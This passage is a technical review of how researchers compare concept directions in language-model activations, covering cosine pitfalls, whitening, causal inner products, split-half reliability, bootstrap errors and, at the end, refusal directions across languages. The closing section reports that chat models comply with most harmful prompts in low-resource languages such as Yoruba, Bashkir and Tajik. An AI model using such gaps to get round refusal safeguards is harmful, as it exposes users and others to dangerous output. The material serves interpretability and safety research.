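The simplest check is to sort the coordinates' contributions to the cosine, uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), by size. If three of 4,096 coordinates contribute 0.4 to a cosine of 0.5, most of the similarity comes from those three. That may still be interesting, for instance if they affect the output, but it doesn't show that the whole direction has stayed the same.

The next step is to recompute the cosine after dropping those coordinates or standardising all of them. Each layer needs its own standard deviations, preferably from a large sample of ordinary text. As with alignment maps, the rule differs for steering vectors and probes. The researcher divides each component of a steering vector by σᵢ. A probe's scores have to stay the same. Since

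wᵢxᵢ = (wᵢσᵢ)zᵢ + wᵢμᵢ

its components have to be multiplied by σᵢ, and the remaining terms go into the constant b. Dividing a probe by σᵢ would exaggerate exactly the differences that standardisation should remove.

Activations can also vary widely along a direction that mixes many coordinates, in which case no single coordinate's contribution to the cosine similarity stands out. The usual remedy is to compute the principal components, the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most, and remove the first few. The result depends on how many are removed. Removing seven left GPT-2's and RoBERTa's last layers in poor agreement with the human ratings, while removing only the first worked better for RoBERTa.

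### Cosine and rank measures in 19 encoders

Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, investigated when cosine fails. The study compares cosine with 18 other measures across 19 encoders (here, any model that turns a sentence into one vector) and seven datasets of sentence pairs. For each encoder and measure, Parupudi correlated the similarity scores with the dataset's labels, such as whether the sentences are paraphrases.

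Nine encoders have more than 1% of their variance in a single coordinate. On these, cosine had an average rank correlation of 0.324 with the labels, and the best alternative improved on it by 0.055. Spearman correlation gave almost all of this gain. It replaces each coordinate with its rank within the vector, so a value of 180 counts only as the largest. In the example above, where the cosine is 0.47, the Spearman correlation would be about 0.003. On the other ten encoders, the best alternative improved on cosine by only 0.001.

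| Encoder | Variance in the largest coordinate | Average cosine of random sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 41.1% | 0.996 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.0% | 0.57 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.2% | 0.47 |
| BERT-base | 1.5% | 0.55 |
| E5-large | 0.2% | 0.70 |

The share of variance in one coordinate predicts the gain with a linear correlation of 0.95, or 0.91 without GPT-2. The average cosine of random sentences predicts it less well, at 0.69. In E5-large, a model trained to compare sentences, random sentences have an average cosine of 0.70, higher than in Qwen2.5-7B, but no coordinate dominates the variance and cosine works well. The constant offset in the example would lead us to expect this.

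Parupudi then removed the ten leading principal components. In the nine encoders with concentrated variance, the average correlation for cosine rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the best alternative's advantage over cosine shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions shrank that advantage by only 10%, so the effect isn't simply due to having fewer dimensions. In the other ten encoders, removing the leading components lowered the correlation for cosine by 0.014. The components carried useful information in those encoders, which is a reason not to remove them from every model by default.

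The experiment compares sentences, and concept directions may behave differently, but it does show that the problem isn't limited to models from 2019. In Qwen2.5-7B, the effective dimension is about 7, or 0.2% of the model's width of 3,584. Even after centring, the cosine between two unrelated vectors with this covariance would have a standard deviation of nearly 0.4. The largest coordinate's share differs by a factor of almost five between Qwen2.5 and Mistral-7B, the newest base models in the study, so a researcher working with a newer model should measure it again.

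### Changing the inner product

Standardising is a special case of changing the inner product, the rule for multiplying two vectors to get a number. A general inner product uses a matrix M, which has to give every nonzero vector a positive squared length:

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀMv

The corresponding cosine is uᵀMv / √(uᵀMu × vᵀMv). If M is the identity matrix, this is the ordinary cosine. If M is diagonal with entries 1/σᵢ², it is the standardised cosine for steering vectors. Full whitening sets M to Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix. This also removes correlations between coordinates, so the activations vary equally in every direction.

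Whitening can remove some apparent disagreements between methods. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard way to fit a linear probe, gives w = Σ⁻¹d, where d is the difference in means and Σ is the covariance within the groups. Before whitening, w and d can have a low cosine similarity. Whitening changes d to Σ^(−1/2)d. The probe must be multiplied by Σ^(1/2) to keep its scores the same, which gives Σ^(1/2)w = Σ^(−1/2)d, so the two vectors become identical.

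*Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives a general argument against relying on the ordinary inner product. Suppose we multiply every activation at one layer by an invertible matrix A and change the next computation so that it first multiplies by A⁻¹. The network's outputs stay the same, but the angles between its activations can change, so what the network computes doesn't determine those angles.

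The argument is correct for networks in general, but in a transformer there is some reason to prefer the original coordinates. Its layers typically rescale each activation by a measure of its size computed in those coordinates. Multiplying the activations by an arbitrary A would therefore usually produce a network that is no longer a standard transformer. This makes the ordinary cosine less arbitrary than the argument implies, though it doesn't make it the right measure.

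### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, also point out that cosines and projections depend on a choice of inner product. They choose one that makes two concepts perpendicular if they are causally separable, meaning they can vary independently. For example, replacing "king" with "queen" changes only the gender, and replacing it with "roi" changes only the language, so these two changes should be perpendicular.

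Their explicit version uses the model's unembedding vectors. Each token y in the vocabulary has one such vector, γ(y), whose dot product with the final activation is the score of y as the next token. If C is the covariance matrix of these vectors over the vocabulary, M = C⁻¹ whitens them. Directions in activation space need M = C instead, because whitening the unembedding vectors must not change the scores.

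Adding a steering vector λ to the final activation changes the score of token y by λ · γ(y). For two vectors λ and λ′, the covariance of these changes over the whole vocabulary is λᵀCλ′. The causal cosine between them is therefore the correlation between their effects on the token scores, which makes it a direct test of functional equivalence. This holds only at the final activation, because a vector added at an earlier layer first passes through non-linear layers, and C doesn't capture their effect on it.

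### Near-orthogonality as an artefact

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) challenges the evidence for this geometry, both in the work on separable concepts and in a later paper on hierarchies. The later paper found, for example, that the vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal". Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue from proofs and experiments that high dimension alone produces such right angles almost everywhere, including where the theory gives no reason for them.

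Whitening adds to the problem. Let z₁, …, z_N be a large set of centred and whitened vectors in d dimensions, so that the average of zⱼzⱼᵀ is the identity matrix. For any one of them,

mean over j of (zᵢ · zⱼ)² = zᵢᵀ zᵢ = ‖zᵢ‖²

If the whitened vectors all have the same length, that length is √d, and their mean squared cosine is d/d² = 1/d, the same as for isotropic random vectors. Whitening produces this value whatever the vectors represent. The effect is stronger with few vectors. If any d linearly independent vectors form the columns of a matrix D, using M = (DDᵀ)⁻¹ makes them exactly perpendicular, even if their ordinary cosines were 0.8.

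This matters when interpreting a comparison by Hu and colleagues, who took the activations of 128 names of people, places and other entities in GPT2-Large, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. With the ordinary inner product, the angles between names were consistently off 90 degrees, and using more names didn't change this. They then replaced it with an inner product defined by the inverse of the average kkᵀ over 100,000 activations k from Wikipedia, which is a version of whitening without centring. The angles moved close to 90 degrees at every layer they show.

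If the names are distributed like the Wikipedia activations, whitening guarantees this result, so it can't show that the new inner product is better. The pairs with the highest remaining similarity were mostly related in meaning, which is more informative. Whitening fixes the average squared cosine but not the similarity of each pair, so these pairs are evidence that the measure still captures some meaning.

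The same paper uses this geometry to score sparse autoencoders, networks that learn a large set of vectors and express each activation as a sum of a few of them. Its "stability" score measures how distinguishable these vectors are, not whether they stay the same across layers. If an autoencoder always uses K vectors at a time, the score is the share of vector pairs with an absolute cosine below 1/(2K − 1). For K = 50, this limit is about 0.010. Random directions would meet it in 37% of pairs in 2,304 dimensions, 45% in 3,584 and 48% in 4,096. On Wikipedia text, autoencoders for models of these widths scored 39% (Gemma-2-2B), 49% (Gemma-2-9B) and 51% (Qwen3.5-9B), so by this measure the learned vectors are barely more distinct than random ones.

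Hu and colleagues propose an autoencoder that doesn't fix K, and it scores above 99% on all three models. Part of the gain may come from using fewer vectors at a time, because a lower K makes the limit easier to meet. Reducing K from 50 to 20 in the fixed-K autoencoder raised the score for Gemma-2-2B from 39% to 85%, and random directions would reach about 78%.

Showing that two concepts are separate therefore requires comparing their cosine with the cosines of random or unrelated directions under the same inner product. *When Language Representations Interact*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that 28 contrasts between pairs of languages in three models are largely separable under a causal inner product. Cosines near zero would be weak support for this, since unrelated directions would give them too. The contrasts that remain similar under the causal inner product are more informative, because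 neither high dimension nor whitening would make them similar.

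## Sentiment and story-based directions estimated twice from separate data

A cosine near zero can mean that two directions are unrelated, or that they were estimated from too few texts. Computing a direction from another sample of texts would give a somewhat different vector. The usual check is to divide the texts into two halves, compute the direction separately in each half and take the cosine between the two results, which is called the split-half agreement. If it is 0.3, then a cosine of 0.3 between two layers or two languages isn't evidence of a difference, because two estimates of the same direction would be no more similar.

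### Sentiment in three languages

*Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (Said, Oguntade and colleagues, 2026) measured split-half agreement for sentiment directions in English, Hausa and Yoruba. Each language had 100 pairs of short messages, four pairs on each of 25 topics. Each pair had one pleased message and one annoyed message. The researchers ran the messages through three sizes of Google's Gemma 4 and through AfroLlama, a model from Jacaranda Health. Each direction is a difference in means, pleased minus annoyed.

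The researchers used ten topics to choose a layer and the other fifteen to measure agreement there. Each split puts seven of the fifteen topics in one half and eight in the other, keeping all four pairs on a topic together. Otherwise both halves might contain messages about late buses, for example, and the two vectors would be similar partly because of the shared topic. The reported agreement is an average over 100 random splits.

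| Model | English | Hausa | Yoruba | Accuracy of a Yoruba probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.852 | 0.703 | 0.101 | 62.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.870 | 0.762 | 0.399 | 68.3% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.804 | 0.598 | 0.185 | 62.5% |
| AfroLlama | 0.737 | 0.589 | 0.329 | 74.2% |

These values come from the last token of each message. Logistic regression probes at the same layers classified 97% to 100% of the English messages correctly. They did much worse in Yoruba, but still better than the 50% expected by chance. They beat chance even in Gemma 4 E2B, where the two halves of the data gave almost perpendicular directions.

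The 100 splits all reuse the same fifteen topics, so averaging over them doesn't tell us how much the result would change with other topics. Said and colleagues estimate this with a jackknife: they remove one topic at a time and recompute the agreement. If T₍₋ⱼ₎ is the agreement without topic j, T̄ is the average of these values and m is the number of topics, the standard error is

√[ (m − 1)/m × Σⱼ (T₍₋ⱼ₎ − T̄)² ]

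The factor in front is close to 1, much larger than the factor in an ordinary variance, because removing one topic of fifteen changes the result only slightly. For Yoruba in Gemma 4 E2B, the 95% interval runs from −0.10 to 0.30. Two random vectors in a space with this many dimensions would rarely have a cosine similarity as high as 0.10, but the interval includes zero.

The order of the languages is more certain than the individual values. The researchers repeated the analysis with twenty different splits of the topics into groups of ten and fifteen, and English came first, Hausa second and Yoruba third in all 77 comparisons where every language had a usable layer. However, the agreement for Yoruba in Gemma 4 E2B varied from −0.117 to 0.275. When they averaged activations over all tokens instead of using only the last token, the order held in 56 of 65 comparisons.

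The models also use more tokens per word in Yoruba (2.6 to 2.9) than in English (1.1). Said and colleagues don't claim that this causes the low agreement. They have only three languages, which also differ in how much training text the models had for each, and testing four models doesn't make up for the small number of languages.

### A reproducible direction for sentence length

High agreement between the two estimates doesn't show that a direction represents the intended concept. In one analysis of AfroLlama in Yoruba, with activations averaged over all tokens, agreement was highest at layer 2 (0.943). Said and colleagues then computed a direction for sentence length by contrasting message pairs that had more words than the median with pairs that had fewer. Its absolute cosine with the "sentiment" direction was 0.997, so the direction that both halves of the data reproduced was almost exactly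 the one for length.

The researchers don't explain how length came to dominate. The cause may be the special token that marks the start of a text, which they included in the average. Language models often give the first token very large activations, and its share of the average is larger in a short message. If the annoyed messages were shorter than the pleased ones, the difference in means would point along the first token's activation. Scherbakov and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving out the first fifty tokens of each story.

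Said and colleagues exclude any layer where the absolute cosine with the length direction is 0.15 or more. No layer passed for AfroLlama in Yoruba with averaged tokens, but at a limit of 0.20, layer 32 passes with an agreement of 0.385. Varying the limit from 0.10 to 0.25 changed which layer was chosen, or whether any layer passed, in 8 of the 24 combinations of model, language and token method, so the result depends partly on the limit. The check also covers only one confound, length. A direction could be just as reproducible because the pleased messages contain more exclamation marks.

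### Classification settles before the direction does

Scherbakov and colleagues had far more data. For each of 1,036 concepts, such as honesty contrasted with deception, they had language models write 1,000 stories expressing the concept and 1,000 expressing its opposite. They could then measure how classification and agreement improve with the number of stories.

AUROC measures how well a direction classifies stories. It is the probability that a randomly chosen story with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen story with the opposite, and chance is 0.5. With 8 stories on each side, the median AUROC was 0.81 to 0.93 in the three models, but two directions from separate sets of that size had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories on each side, AUROC reached 0.985 to 0.997 and the cosine 0.91 to 0.93. Directions from two halves of the full set, with 500 stories on each side,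 had a cosine of 0.994 to 0.995.

A noisy direction can classify well because its error adds only a little random variation to each score. In a space with many dimensions, the texts don't vary much along any one direction, so the two groups remain apart as long as the estimate keeps a fair component along the true direction. Suppose the variation among stories is spread evenly over 50 dimensions and is large enough that two 8-story directions have a cosine of 0.43. A classifier based on one of them would have an AUROC of about 0.92. With 128 stories the AUROC would be 0.98, and a perfect direction would reach only 0.985.

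### Agreement as a function of sample size

The growth in agreement follows from a short calculation. Suppose that the activation difference for text pair i is d + εᵢ, where d is the true direction and εᵢ is noise with mean zero. Averaging n pairs gives d + e, and the expected squared length of the error e is T/n, where T is the total variance of a single difference over all coordinates. For two separate samples, the errors are independent. The dot product of the two estimates is then about ‖d‖², since the terms with errors average to zero, and each estimate has a squared length of about ‖d‖² + T/n. The expected agreement is therefore approximately

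r = ‖d‖² / (‖d‖² + T/n) = 1 / (1 + k/n), with k = T/‖d‖²

The noise-to-signal ratio k is also the sample size at which agreement reaches 0.5. If the researcher draws the two groups of texts independently instead of in pairs, T is the sum of the two groups' total variances.

In the story experiment, the middle of the agreement range at 8 stories is 0.43, which gives k = 8 × (1/0.43 − 1) ≈ 10.6. This value of k predicts the agreement at every other sample size.

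| Stories on each side | Predicted with k = 10.6 | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.43 (fitted) | 0.39 to 0.47 |
| 128 | 0.92 | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| 250 | 0.96 | 0.988 to 0.990 |
| 500 | 0.98 | 0.994 to 0.995 |

The predicted cosine is accurate at 128 stories but too low at 250 and 500. At 500, it is about 0.02 below 1, while the measured cosine is 0.005 or 0.006 below 1. The mismatch comes from a change in sampling, not from the formula. Every story about honesty has a partner about deception with the same characters and situation. For the samples of 8 and 128, Scherbakov and colleagues drew the two sides independently, so a sample could contain an honest fisherman and a deceptive accountant. For the larger samples they kept partners together, so whatever the partners share cancels in the subtraction.

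Fitting the formula to the larger samples alone gives k between 2.5 and 3.0 at both 250 and 500 stories. Matching therefore removed about three quarters of the noise, as much as collecting four times as many stories would have. With k = 2.75, matched samples of 8 stories should have an agreement of about 0.74 instead of 0.43.

The formula can also show how much data a study would need for a usable estimate. For the sentiment directions, sample size is best counted in topics, because each split keeps topics whole. For English in Gemma 4 E2B, an agreement of 0.852 between halves of about 7.5 topics implies k ≈ 1.3 topics, so an agreement of 0.9 would require about 12 topics per sample. For Yoruba in the same model, k is about 67 topics, so the same agreement would require about 600 topics per sample. Even using the upper end of the confidence interval for the Yoruba agreement, it would require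 more than 150.

The value of k depends partly on the concept. Concepts whose directions converged most slowly in one model also did so in the others, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.96. Truthfulness versus lying, loyalty versus betrayal and goal alignment versus goal misgeneralization were all among the slowest 5% in every model. Scherbakov and colleagues found that they could predict the speed from the words alone, because directions converge more slowly when the two sides of a contrast use similar vocabulary (rank correlation about 0.6). Similar vocabulary probably makes the difference between the means smaller, and so k larger. Some of the most reproducible directions may therefore owe part of their reproducibility to differences in vocabulary.

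### Correcting a cosine for noise

Split-half agreement describes directions from half the data, while researchers usually go on to use all of it. To find the agreement expected between two full-sized samples, rewrite the formula as k/n = (1 − r)/r and replace n with 2n:

g = 1 / (1 + (1 − r)/(2r)) = 2r / (1 + r)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published in 1910 for psychological tests. Here g is the reliability of the full sample. In the story data, directions from quarters of the stories had a median cosine of about 0.989. From this, the formula predicts a cosine of 0.9945 between directions from halves, and the observed values were 0.994 to 0.995.

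The same model gives the cosine to expect between two different directions. Let a and b be the true directions, with reliabilities g_a and g_b. Noise lengthens the first estimate to ‖a‖/√g_a and the second to ‖b‖/√g_b, but leaves the expected dot product at a · b if the errors are independent. The observed cosine is then approximately

cos(a, b) × √(g_a × g_b)

Statisticians call this shrinkage attenuation. In Gemma 4 E2B, the sentiment direction has a reliability of 0.18 for Yoruba and 0.92 for English, so even if the true directions were identical, their observed cosine would be only √(0.18 × 0.92) ≈ 0.41. Someone who found a cosine of 0.4 and concluded that the model represents sentiment differently in the two languages could be wrong. In Gemma 4 12B, the reliabilities are 0.31 and 0.89, and identical directions would have an observed cosine of about 0.53.

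Said and colleagues use this correction to compare messages by native writers with human and machine translations of English messages into the same language. The evidence for a real difference from the native direction is stronger for machine translations, even though their median cosine with it is higher (0.398, compared with 0.338 for human translations). The human translations have the lowest split-half agreement of all the sources in 14 of 15 combinations. After allowing for this, the interval for the gap between the observed cosine and the one expected from identical directions included zero in all 12 combinations where the researchers could compute it. For machine translations, the interval excluded zero in 7 of 15. These intervals are approximate, and the researchers didn't adjust them for the number of comparisons.

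The correction can fail in several ways:

- The errors may not be independent. Said and colleagues also translated the native messages into English and back. The resulting directions were closer to the native ones than the formula allows even for identical directions, in all 15 combinations. For Hausa in Gemma 4 E2B, the cosine was 0.889 and the expected value 0.814. A back-translated message keeps the peculiarities of the original, so both directions contain much of the same error.
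- When the reliabilities are low, the correction divides one small and uncertain number by another. For human translation into Yoruba in Gemma 4 E2B, the observed cosine was 0.058 and the expected value 0.082. The ratio of 0.71 looks informative, but the interval for the observed cosine runs from −0.16 to 0.28. If the split-half agreement is negative, there is no valid correction at all.
- A reproducible mistake counts as signal. The sentence-length direction would have a reliability of 0.97.
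- The derivation treats the average of a ratio as the ratio of the averages. This works when the noise is spread over many dimensions. If a few outlier dimensions hold most of the noise, individual cosines can be far from the expected value.

### Probe weights and differences in means

Two studies can also disagree because they compute their directions differently. An ideal linear classifier has the weights Σ⁻¹d, where d is the difference in means and Σ is the covariance within the groups, so it gives more weight to coordinates that vary little.

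Suppose the difference in means is (10, 1) and the two coordinates have variances of 100 and 1. The classifier's weights are then (10/100, 1/1) = (0.1, 1). The two vectors have a dot product of 2 and lengths of 10.05 and 1.005, so their cosine is 0.20. Both are correct, but they measure different things. The difference in means is how far the average activation moves, mostly along the first coordinate, while the weights are the combination of coordinates that best separates the groups. The classifier would have an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.76 for the difference in means. Within each group, their scores would have a correlation of 0.71, so the two vectors rank texts much more similarly than one would expect from their cosine.

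In real data the gap is usually smaller. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, computed probe weights and differences in means for six areas of moral judgement, including care, fairness and loyalty, in the open model OLMo-2 1B. Each vector came from 32 pairs of a moral sentence and a similar neutral one. The cosine between the two vectors for an area was 0.67 to 0.72. The choice of method also affected how similar the areas appeared to one another. At the first layer, the mean cosine between different areas' directions was 0.22 with probe weights and 0.41 with differences in means.

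In the sentiment study, differences in means reproduced better than probe weights. Said and colleagues computed the split-half agreement of both vectors at the same layers and on the same splits. The difference in means had the higher agreement in all 23 combinations they could test, and the interval for the gap excluded zero in 17 of them. For English in Gemma 4 E2B with the last token, agreement was 0.858 for differences in means and 0.516 for probe weights.

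One likely reason is that a probe trained on about 30 pairs has far more weights than examples. Many different vectors separate the training messages perfectly, and small details of the sample determine which one training produces. Computing a difference in means doesn't involve choosing among many possible vectors.

The comparison isn't quite even, though, because the researchers chose the layers to maximize the agreement of the differences in means and used a single setting for the probes' penalty on large weights. They also trained the probes on standardized activations and then divided each weight by that coordinate's standard deviation before taking the cosine, which emphasizes the coordinates that vary least. The probes' scores on new texts might have agreed more closely. Neither the cosine nor the scores would show whether two different estimates have equal effects in steering.

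### Speakers, neutral texts and other shared data

Shared data can make two concepts look more alike than they are, as it did for the back-translated messages. In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, Kuli (2026) examined this in Moshi, a speech model that listens and talks at the same time. Ten speakers had recorded sentences in angry, happy, sad, surprised and neutral voices. Kuli subtracted the mean activation on neutral recordings from the mean on each emotion, using 800 recordings per emotion.

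When all the directions came from the same ten speakers, directions for different emotions looked quite similar. For example, the cosine between angry and happy was 0.69 at layer 24. Kuli then divided the speakers into two groups of five and compared directions only across the groups, and the cosines between different emotions fell by about a third.

Kuli attributes the drop to speaker identity, but the first comparison also used the same neutral mean to compute both directions, which alone raises the cosine. The split removes the part of this effect that comes from the particular speakers and recordings. Recomputing the same-speaker cosines with separate neutral recordings for each emotion would show how much of the drop comes from errors in the neutral mean.

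The split also gives a baseline for judging the remaining similarity between emotions. Across the two groups of speakers, the angry direction had a cosine of 0.65 with itself and 0.60 with surprise. The happy direction had a cosine of 0.60 with itself and 0.59 with surprise. If the surprise direction is about as reproducible as these two, the attenuation formula gives a cosine above 0.9 between the true surprise direction and each of the other two. Sad was clearly separate, because its cosine with itself was 0.58 higher than its cosine with any other emotion.

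The steering results were consistent with these angles. When Kuli steered towards anger or surprise, a separate emotion classifier gave a higher score to happiness than to the intended emotion, while steering towards sadness worked. Yet a probe at layer 24 classified angry, happy and surprised recordings with 68% accuracy, where chance is 33%. The model's activations therefore differ between these three emotions, but the differences from neutral mostly capture what the emotions have in common.

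Reblitz-Richardson measured the effect of a shared neutral class using six concepts with no obvious connection, such as verb tense, grammaticality and sentiment. When each concept had its own matched neutral sentences, the mean cosine between the probes' weights was 0.013. When all six used the same 40 neutral sentences, it was 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected geometrically for unrelated means of equal length. The six moral areas had a mean cosine of 0.26 with matched neutral sentences, so a shared neutral class can't explain their similarity. Reblitz-Richardson points out that emotional tone still could explain it, since moral sentences tend to be more emotional than neutral ones.

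### Variation that the halves have in common

Split-half agreement shows only that a direction is stable across whatever differs between the halves. If both halves use the same prompt wording or the same kind of text, their agreement doesn't show whether the direction would stay the same with different wording or in another genre.

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, used split-half agreement as a ceiling for the cosine between two directions. They asked four models to classify 768 patients as at high or low risk of diabetes, and the prompt stated the relative cost of the two kinds of error. Raising the cost of a missed diagnosis from 2 to 20 times that of a false alarm should push the model towards "high", and raising the cost of a false alarm in the same way should push it towards "low". They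 computed a direction for each change. If the activations reflect the meaning of the costs, the two directions should tend to point opposite ways, but if they mostly reflect the size of the number, the directions should be similar.

To find the cosine's ceiling, they split the patients into two halves and estimated the same direction in each. In Llama-3.1-70B, the cosine between the two cost directions was close to this ceiling for the first 30 layers, so the two changes in cost were practically indistinguishable there. It then fell to around 0.8. A direction from one kind of cost also ranked prompts about the other kind in the same order, never in reverse. With one of the three wordings they tested, however, the model correctly changed its answers in opposite ways for the two changes in cost. A model's answers can therefore change in opposite ways even when the two directions share a large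 component.

This ceiling accounts only for variation between patients. Every prompt in a comparison uses the same sentence to state the costs, so the wording is identical in both halves. Wording strongly affected the models' answers, and only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording responded correctly to both kinds of cost. Splitting by wording would give a more relevant ceiling, though three wordings are too few to do it well. The two cost directions also come from the same patients, so their errors aren't independent and their cosine could exceed the ceiling.

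Story directions estimated from two random halves of the stories had a cosine similarity of at least 0.994. But two language models had written the stories, and each half contained stories by both, so this comparison could miss differences between the models' stories. Scherbakov and colleagues also compared a direction estimated from one model's stories with a direction estimated from the other's.

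| Group left out | AUROC on that group | Cosine with the group's own direction |
|---|---|---|
| One language of five | 0.997 to 0.999 | 0.947 to 0.959 |
| One genre of ten | 0.999 to 1.000 | 0.914 to 0.920 |
| One writer of two | 0.993 to 0.998 | 0.865 to 0.873 |

Sampling noise can't account for these cosines. With k = 2.75, noise alone would lower the cosine only to about 0.99 between the two writers' directions, and to at least 0.96 in the other comparisons. The directions differ systematically, by almost 30 degrees between the writers, but this barely affects classification.

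The prompt around the story also matters. Scherbakov and colleagues presented the same stories in five formats, for example as plain text, as a user's message or as the assistant's reply to a request for a story. They took activations only from the story's tokens. Across the three model families, the mean cosine was 0.972 to 0.983 for the two most similar formats and 0.897 to 0.923 for the two least similar. The researchers call the vectors almost identical, which seems generous for the lower values. Those correspond to angles of 23 to 26 degrees, while vectors from two halves of the stories differ by about 6 degrees. The two least similar formats also use different versions of the model, one base and one trained for chat, so the prompt may not account for the whole change.

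Switching from one format to another changes the directions of different concepts in similar ways. Ten directions account for 71% to 75% of the change, compared with less than 1% if it were equally likely to point anywhere. Concepts about response style, such as verbosity or mentioning one's training, change most, while comforting versus tormenting hardly changes. A concept's sensitivity to the format was unrelated to how quickly its direction converged, so high split-half agreement doesn't predict stability across prompts.

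### Bootstrap resamples are not independent halves

Some studies use bootstrapping to check whether a direction is stable. They draw a new sample of the same size from the existing texts, with replacement, recompute the direction and take its cosine with the original. Reblitz-Richardson did this 200 times for each moral area and layer, and called a direction stable if the mean cosine was above 0.8. In layers 6 to 15 of OLMo-2 1B, almost all directions met this threshold, while earlier layers mostly had mean cosines between 0.74 and 0.80.

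These values are much less reassuring than the same values would be for split-half agreement. A bootstrap sample contains about 63% of the original texts, some of them several times, and the direction it is compared with comes from all of them. Suppose the texts contain no signal at all, so that the difference in means is the average of n unrelated noise vectors. The bootstrap estimate weights each vector by the number of times it was drawn. That number averages 1 and its square averages about 2, so the squared length of the bootstrap estimate is about twice that of the original, while their dot product equals the original's squared length. The expected cosine is

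1/√2 ≈ 0.71

When a difference in means contains some signal, the same argument gives a bootstrap cosine of 1/√(2 − r), where r is the cosine between the directions estimated from two independent samples of the full size.

| Bootstrap cosine | Agreement between independent samples |
|---|---|
| 0.71 | 0 |
| 0.74 | 0.17 |
| 0.80 | 0.44 |
| 0.85 | 0.62 |
| 0.95 | 0.89 |

A direction whose cosine with its replication is only 0.44 would therefore pass the threshold of 0.8. The conversion isn't exact for the probe weights that Reblitz-Richardson bootstrapped, but the resamples overlap with the original data in the same way.

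A test on independent texts gave much lower values. Reblitz-Richardson recomputed the moral directions in the larger OLMo-2 7B from short scenarios that psychologists had written and validated, with five scenarios per area. The cosines between these directions and those from the original sentences were between 0.07 and 0.21. Five scenarios give a very noisy estimate, so the low cosines aren't good evidence that the directions differ. If the original directions only just passed the threshold, the formulas above would predict a cosine of about 0.22 even for identical true directions. The positive cosines are encouraging, but they don't establish that the two sets of texts give the same direction.

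Bootstrapping is still useful for estimating uncertainty. Said and colleagues use it for probe accuracy, resampling whole topics while keeping the trained probe fixed. The problem arises only when someone interprets the cosine between a resample's direction and the original direction as if the two came from independent data.

### Agreement among individual differences

More texts bring the estimated direction closer to the true average, but they don't make the individual texts more alike. A 2025 workshop paper by Braun and colleagues and Braun's 2026 master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, examine how similar the individual examples are. According to Kuli, this work uses the cosine similarities among the activation differences averaged into a steering vector to predict how reliably the vector steers. Steering tends to be more reliable when the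 differences for individual pairs point in similar directions.

With n = 1, the formula for agreement gives an expected cosine of about 1/(1 + k) between two single differences. For the matched stories, k = 2.75, so the expected cosine is about 0.27, while averages of 500 such differences have a cosine above 0.99. Averages over a large sample can therefore have a high cosine even when k is large.

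A large k may arise because the stories have different characters and settings, which make the individual differences vary for reasons unrelated to the concept. A more precise average would then be a better steering vector. But it may also arise because the concept shifts activations differently in different contexts. For example, deceiving a friend and deceiving an auditor may involve separate directions. The average can then be reproducible and still suit neither context well, and collecting more stories wouldn't help.

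## The refusal direction compared across languages, by cosine and by transfer

Researchers usually estimate a chat model's refusal direction as the difference in means between harmful and harmless requests. Two studies computed this direction in many languages with the same procedure, and their conclusions seem to conflict. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found approximately parallel directions across languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added three languages with little training text and found a direction parallel to the English one in only one of them.

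### Fourteen languages, then three more

Wang and colleagues translated English prompts into 13 languages with Google Translate. In each language, they took 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts and computed the difference in means at every layer and at several token positions. These positions are comparable across languages because they all come after the user's request, where the chat format inserts the same few tokens before the reply in every language. For each language, the researchers kept the vector with the most influence on refusals as the refusal direction.

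They then compared each language's refusal direction with the differences in means of the other languages, in three chat models. The cosines were consistently high near where they had extracted the refusal direction, peaking around layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B, layers 15 to 19 in Qwen2.5-7B and layers 19 to 23 in Gemma-2-9B.

The models refuse more often in some languages than in others. Llama complied with 1.9% of 572 harmful prompts in English and 82.9% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues call a language safety-aligned if the model refuses reliably in it, and they claim universality only for such languages. Yoruba was the one clear exception, so their data can't show whether it is a special case.

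Ivanova tested this with Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir on one model, Qwen2.5-14B. The model complied with 4.9% of harmful prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. At layer 30, where the English direction came from, the Belarusian direction was close to the English one. The cosine between the Bashkir and English directions was about −0.01, and the Tajik and Yoruba directions also diverged from the English one. But the Bashkir vectors were most similar to the English direction at layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik vectors at layers 20 to 25. Ivanova concludes that the model has a refusal signal in these languages too, but at a different depth.

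### Which cell of the grid to report

Both studies compute a grid of cosines for each pair of languages. If s is the source language's refusal direction, from one fixed layer and position, and t(l, p) is the target language's difference in means at layer l and position p, the entries are

G(l, p) = cos(s, t(l, p))

Qwen2.5-14B has 48 layers, so with five positions the grid has 240 entries. There are several ways to reduce such comparisons to one number.

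| Score | Where the two directions come from |
|---|---|
| Same-layer cosine | The same layer and position, fixed in advance |
| Best-layer cosine | For each direction, the layer where it has the largest effect on the model's behaviour |
| Maximum cosine | Whichever layers and positions give the highest value |

The −0.01 for Bashkir is a same-layer cosine, while "layers 35 to 40" is the location of a maximum.

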